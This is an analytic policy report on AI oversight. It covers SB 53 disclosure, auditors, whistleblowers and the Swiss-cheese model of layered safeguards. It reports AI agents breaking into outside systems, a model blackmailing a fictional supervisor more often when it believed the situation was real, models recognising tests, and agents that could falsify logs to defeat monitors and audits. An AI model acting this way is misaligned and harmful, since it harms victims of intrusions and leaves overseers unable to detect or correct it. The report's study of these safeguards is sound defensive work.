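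OpenAI came first in Wang and colleagues' scoring, with 83 per cent. A year later its agents were breaking into other organisations' systems, and it took weeks to understand what they were doing. A company can therefore score highly for disclosure and still have poor control of its agents. Wang and colleagues could credit only what companies had made public, so a company with a zero for weight security may have had no precautions or may have kept them secret.

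*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so companies could fix much of the shortfall by copying competitors. Most frameworks did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or state the level of capability at which the company would pause development, so officials considering a shutdown could not hold those companies to such thresholds.

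*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and use after release. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect the new indicators and companies added to the index that year. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, which suggests that companies can disclose much more when they want to.

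All three studies appeared before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they cannot show whether the law has improved disclosure.

### Tests that developers choose and models recognise

SB 53 leaves the content of a safety report largely to the company. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Two developers could therefore report equally good results from tests of very different difficulty. Anthropic, for example, published both its monitor's perfect score on synthetic transcripts and the monitor's near-total failure against a METR tester's best strategy. Publishing only the first result would have been truthful but badly misleading.

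Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model recognises it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. This means that, given one random record of each kind, it would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. The human baseline was 0.92.

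Models sometimes say, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. The model could have recognised tests more often than that, since it may not write down everything it notices.

Recognition matters most if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the fictional supervisor in 55.1 per cent of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs in which it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic did not control which belief the model formed, so some of the gap may have another cause. But suppose that belief explained all of it, and that a model recognised a share r of its tests. The developer would then measure a blackmail rate of

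55.1 × (1 − r) + 6.5 × r per cent.

The measured rate would be about 31 per cent if the model recognised half its tests, and about 11 per cent if it recognised nine in ten. A developer could publish the 11 per cent figure in good faith, even though it is a fifth of the rate when the model thought the situation was real.

These measurements come from 2025 models, and newer ones are presumably better at spotting a test. One remedy is to study what models do in ordinary work as well as in tests. OpenAI found the Medicare breach months later by searching old agent runs. It said reviewing about 50 petabytes of data was costing more than $500,000 a day and using around 7,000 dedicated processors. An outside auditor could not repeat that search without the company's data and a great deal of its hardware.

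### Would outside auditors do better?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which helped shape SB 53, called its approach "trust but verify". Developers would design their own precautions, and others would check them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how to carry out the law, concludes that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure officials get enough information about serious incidents.

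Auditors could address two of the weaknesses by choosing harder tests than the developer did and reading text that the developer had withheld from the public. How honestly they report may depend on who hires them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limits, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

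Checking an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the incentive probably does. An auditor that depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed. If a public body assigned auditors at random, they would have much less reason to be lenient.

Finding enough independent experts may be difficult. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since moved to Anthropic and another to California's emergency office, and a member of the paper's advisory group now works at OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, but they suggest that developers, regulators and auditors will compete for the same few experts.

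### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator would work inside the company and could follow tests and incidents as they happened, whereas an auditor usually arrives afterwards. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed using embedded evaluators and committed his company to doing so. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to ANI.

The best evidence so far is METR's short visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, which produced an independent account of why the agents acted as they did. But an evaluator already in place on 27 June might have questioned the decision to let the cyber test continue, if OpenAI had shown them the alert.

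Outside evaluators can also tell lawmakers things that companies are unlikely to emphasise in their own reports. METR has testified to Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

Evaluators would need a guaranteed right to see incident records and to alert an authority for such a scheme to work when a company has something to hide. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company could withdraw both. They would also lack SB 53's protection against retaliation, which covers only the developer's own employees.

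### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a dangerous decision before any auditor does, but can face retaliation for speaking up. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing vested shares. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. SB 53's ban on retaliation should reduce the risk of speaking up, and a whistleblower who sues successfully can recover legal fees, according to the National Law Review.

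There is little evidence yet that this protection brings incidents to light. In published accounts, none of the three disclosures compared above came from an employee's report. More than 1,100 AI company staff signed a statement in the summer of 2026 asking the federal government to help build tools for pacing AI development, but signing a public appeal is much less risky than giving officials the details of an employer's incident.

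The law's wording may also discourage people from reporting the most important cases. An OpenAI responder who disagreed with the decision of 27 June would have had to decide whether agents misusing a package store amounted to a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. The alert turned out to be important, but a cautious employee might well have kept quiet at the time. Reporting would be easier if the law protected anyone who reports a breach of a safety framework or an unauthorised intrusion in good faith, regardless of the damage caused.

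### When a report arrives and nothing happens

None of these remedies guarantees that the recipient will act. Services Australia had OpenAI's email for five days before it took the portal offline. The delay did no known harm, because the agent's test had ended months earlier. If an agent had still been moving through the network, the delay could have made the email useless.

A report about a live incident should therefore go to a named duty officer who can answer at any hour and has the authority to act on it. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. In the United States, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants to combine compulsory reporting with a government power to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. That power would let officials respond to a report,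 but halting deployment alone would not have stopped the agent in the Medicare case, because it was running in one of OpenAI's internal tests.

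## How much protection do the layers give together?

Every measure described so far has gaps. The usual argument for combining imperfect safeguards is that one may stop what another misses. How much protection they give together depends largely on whether they fail for different reasons.

### From nuclear plants to AI

The idea comes from research on industrial accidents. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason studied disasters such as the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge. He argued that a single mistake almost never causes harm in a well-protected system, because several failures have to combine to open a "trajectory of opportunity" through all the defences.

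Many of those failures are latent, meaning that managers, designers or maintenance staff introduced them long before the accident. Reason cites an industry analysis of events at nuclear plants, in which operators had initiated only about 8 per cent of 387 root causes. In the July breach, OpenAI's limited monitoring of its models' reasoning during tests was a latent failure.

In the Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces how Reason developed the model in several steps over ten years, with direct influence from the engineer John Wreathall. Safety professionals now call it the Swiss cheese model, as Reason himself did in *Human error* (2000).

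*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applied the model to AI and counted transparency among the slices, along with measures such as information security and anomaly detection. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared layered safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections substantially although none is fully effective. The 2026 edition described this approach, also called defence in depth, as a common response to the fact that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable. It also noted that systems in older industries often have to meet a numerical reliability target. Computer scientists cannot yet give such assurances for AI, so the failure rates in the calculations below are only illustrative.

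### Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten

Suppose that three safeguards each fail in 10 per cent of emergencies, and that any one of them can stop the harm alone. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a common cause, such as falsified logs, disables all three in 5 per cent of emergencies. Each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, so in the other 95 per cent of emergencies it fails with a probability q that satisfies

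0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10.

This gives q ≈ 0.053. If the remaining failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5 per cent.

That is about fifty times as often. Someone who tested each safeguard separately would find a 10 per cent failure rate in both cases, and so could not tell the two cases apart.

Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten independent techniques that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together in one case out of ten billion. If they always failed together, using all ten would give no more protection than using one.

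The table shows what happens when someone tries to improve the three safeguards.

| Safeguards | How often all of them fail |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 0.1% |
| Three, with a common cause in 5% of emergencies | 5.01% |
| The same three, plus an equally good fourth that shares the common cause | 5.00% |
| The same three, plus a fourth that fails half the time, but independently | 2.5% |
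| Three, with the common cause reduced to 1% of emergencies | 1.1% |

A poor safeguard that fails for different reasons from the others can therefore add much more protection than a good one that shares their weakness. Dung and Mai think AI safety research should often follow this principle. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and tentatively found that the ones easiest to adopt, including training on human feedback, share almost all their weaknesses. Their analysis is theoretical and does not cover shutdowns or disclosure laws, but it suggests shared weaknesses are common.

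### Links and layers

The calculation assumed that any one safeguard could stop the harm alone. Monitoring, reporting and a shutdown order do not fit that assumption, because they are links in a chain and one broken link defeats it. If each works nine times in ten, independently, the chain fails in

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

of emergencies, compared with 0.1 per cent for three true layers.

Real layers come from having more than one chain. A developer might detect the behaviour, decide to act and stop the model. Separately, a victim might detect the attack and report it to an official, who orders a shutdown. If each chain has three such links and they share none, both fail in 0.27² ≈ 7 per cent of emergencies. If both depend on the developer's logs for their first link, the figure nearly doubles:

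0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19² ≈ 13 per cent.

Here 0.19 is the chance that at least one of a chain's other two links fails.

Hugging Face's alarm in July 2026 started such a second chain, but nobody could use it to tell which data centre to shut down while the attacking model was unidentified.

### Common causes of failure

The simplest shared cause of failure is a monitor that misses dangerous behaviour. The developer then has nothing to report, auditors who read its records find nothing, and officials have no grounds for an order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that some safeguards work without anyone detecting a danger first. For example, a fixed limit on what an agent can access still applies when the monitor has failed.

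One company may also run the model, the monitor and the switch, so a single misjudgement or commercial pressure affects all three. When OpenAI's staff let the cyber test continue on 27 June, no outsider could question them.

People sometimes switch off several safeguards on purpose. The plan for a test at Chernobyl required staff to turn off the emergency core cooling system, and the operators later disabled the reactor's remaining defences as they improvised. OpenAI's July cyber test also ran without the models' usual safeguards, though the consequences were far smaller. In both cases, people removed protections just when they were pushing the system hardest.

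A capable AI system could also deliberately create a common cause of failure. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that open and close at random and line up by chance, but Colgan and colleagues expect an adversarial system to try to arrange several failures at once. In the leased hall, an agent that falsified its logs would deceive the firm, any auditor who relied on them and any official who asked the firm for evidence. The 2025 edition of the safety report similarly considered layered defences unlikely to be enough on their own, because they focus on preventing accidents.

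Using safeguards from different companies helps less than it might seem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, separately developed models may process information in similar ways and share vulnerabilities, so a second company's monitor could miss the same attack as the first. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that people have to investigate whether safeguards are independent rather than infer it from their number. For example, testers could falsify the main logs in a drill and see whether anything else raises the alarm.

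### How disclosure and shutdown support each other

An inventory of where a model runs would help both measures. The developer needs one to stop every copy without making late discoveries, as OpenAI did in July, and an official needs one to know which company and data centre to call. If an authority also held the inventory in confidence, it could use the list even when the developer's systems were compromised. The inventory would not include stolen copies of the model, and it would be valuable to thieves.

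Agreed thresholds make both safeguards more effective. Few developers' safety frameworks set definite ones, but suppose a framework promised to pause any model that entered an outside company's systems. An official could cite that promise as grounds for an order, without having to decide during the emergency whether a break-in was serious enough. The developer would also take its threshold more seriously if an official could enforce it.

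Rehearsals give a developer something useful to disclose, such as how long a shutdown took and how many copies it missed. A real shutdown can also preserve records that help the developer improve its monitors. Reason considered accident reporting the minimum form of such feedback. He cites research from 1983 in which an effective safety information system was the second-best way to tell safe companies from unsafe ones, after senior managers' concern for safety. This is some reason to expect that reporting can improve safety as well as satisfy regulators, though the research did not concern AI.

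The two measures can also work against each other. A company that expects a report to lead to a shutdown has an incentive to delay the report or play down the incident. The protections in Moran's reporting bill would reduce that incentive but not remove it.

Neither measure makes a model safe. A report describes a fault and a shutdown suspends its effects, but the model will have the same tendencies when the company restarts it. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing systems back in a limited "safe mode" while staff check that the threat has gone. The measures also don't undo harm. The passwords and keys that the July agents had read were still compromised after the agents were stopped.

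### Is partial protection worth having?

Supporters regard the two measures as a necessary minimum. The power to shut down a data centre might still stop the agent in the leased hall even if it could not stop a superintelligent system, and some of the preparations are easy to make. Gruetzemacher compares automatic circuit-breakers for AI with the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall rapidly and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. He thinks they could come into use now with relatively little political difficulty, mainly for accidental losses of control. He would design them to disconnect the AI system if the breaker itself were compromised, so that an attack on the breaker would cause an outage instead of leaving the agent running.

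This position assumes that moderately dangerous systems will arrive before any that can defeat every safeguard, and that people will use the time to improve their defences. The events of 2026 fit both assumptions so far. The July agents could break into another company, but OpenAI could still shut them down, and it then extended its monitoring. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because a dangerous system could arrive first.

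Some advocates of halting AI development fear that partial safeguards will reassure people without protecting them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses "safetywash" to mean presenting research as progress on safety when it does little to reduce the risk. James Reason had noticed that managers would similarly answer a bad safety record by listing the safety devices they had installed.

The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the most forceful case for a halt. It argues that companies have repeatedly explained away warning signs, for instance by saying that a model was too incompetent to steal its own weights. If they keep doing this, it argues, only the models' limited abilities will prevent an escape, and a smarter-than-human system would conceal its plans until it was too late to respond.

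The argument depends on AI systems becoming able and inclined to hide before people can reliably detect them. If so, extra layers would add little, because one adversary could defeat them all. OpenAI's decision of 27 June supports the claim about dismissed warnings. The pauses later that summer and the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra count against it, since companies evidently do act on some warnings. Governments would also have to enforce a halt, which would require inspections, records of where chips are and a way to stop anyone who broke the rules. Dung and Mai take the more moderate view that developers should proceed more cautiously if their safeguards share most of their weaknesses.

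Other critics would rely on legal liability. A developer knows its own system better than legislators do, and if it has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to find the most effective precautions. This assumes victims can identify who harmed them and prove it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices and that several companies may share responsibility, as they would in the leased hall. Victims may not even notice the harm, as the Medicare breach showed. Liability therefore needs some form of disclosure. It is also a weak deterrent against a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

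Better security is more plausibly an independent layer. It protects a hospital or a utility no matter who built the agent or where its copies run, even if the developer has noticed nothing. Gruetzemacher argues that people need not outsmart a superintelligent system if their defences, such as cryptographic authorisation enforced by hardware, rest on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. He considers this politically easier than pausing development. But enough organisations would have to fix their weaknesses before capable agents found them. The July agents got into Hugging Face with credentials that its users had left exposed.

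There is also a case for relying on existing company and government controls, which can work quickly and need no new law, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. This approach depends on the company being willing to shut down its own model, or on an existing law happening to cover the danger. It also usually leaves one company in control of the model, the monitoring and the shutdown. An outside authority could reduce that shared weakness if it had its own sources of information and did not rely on the company's logs.
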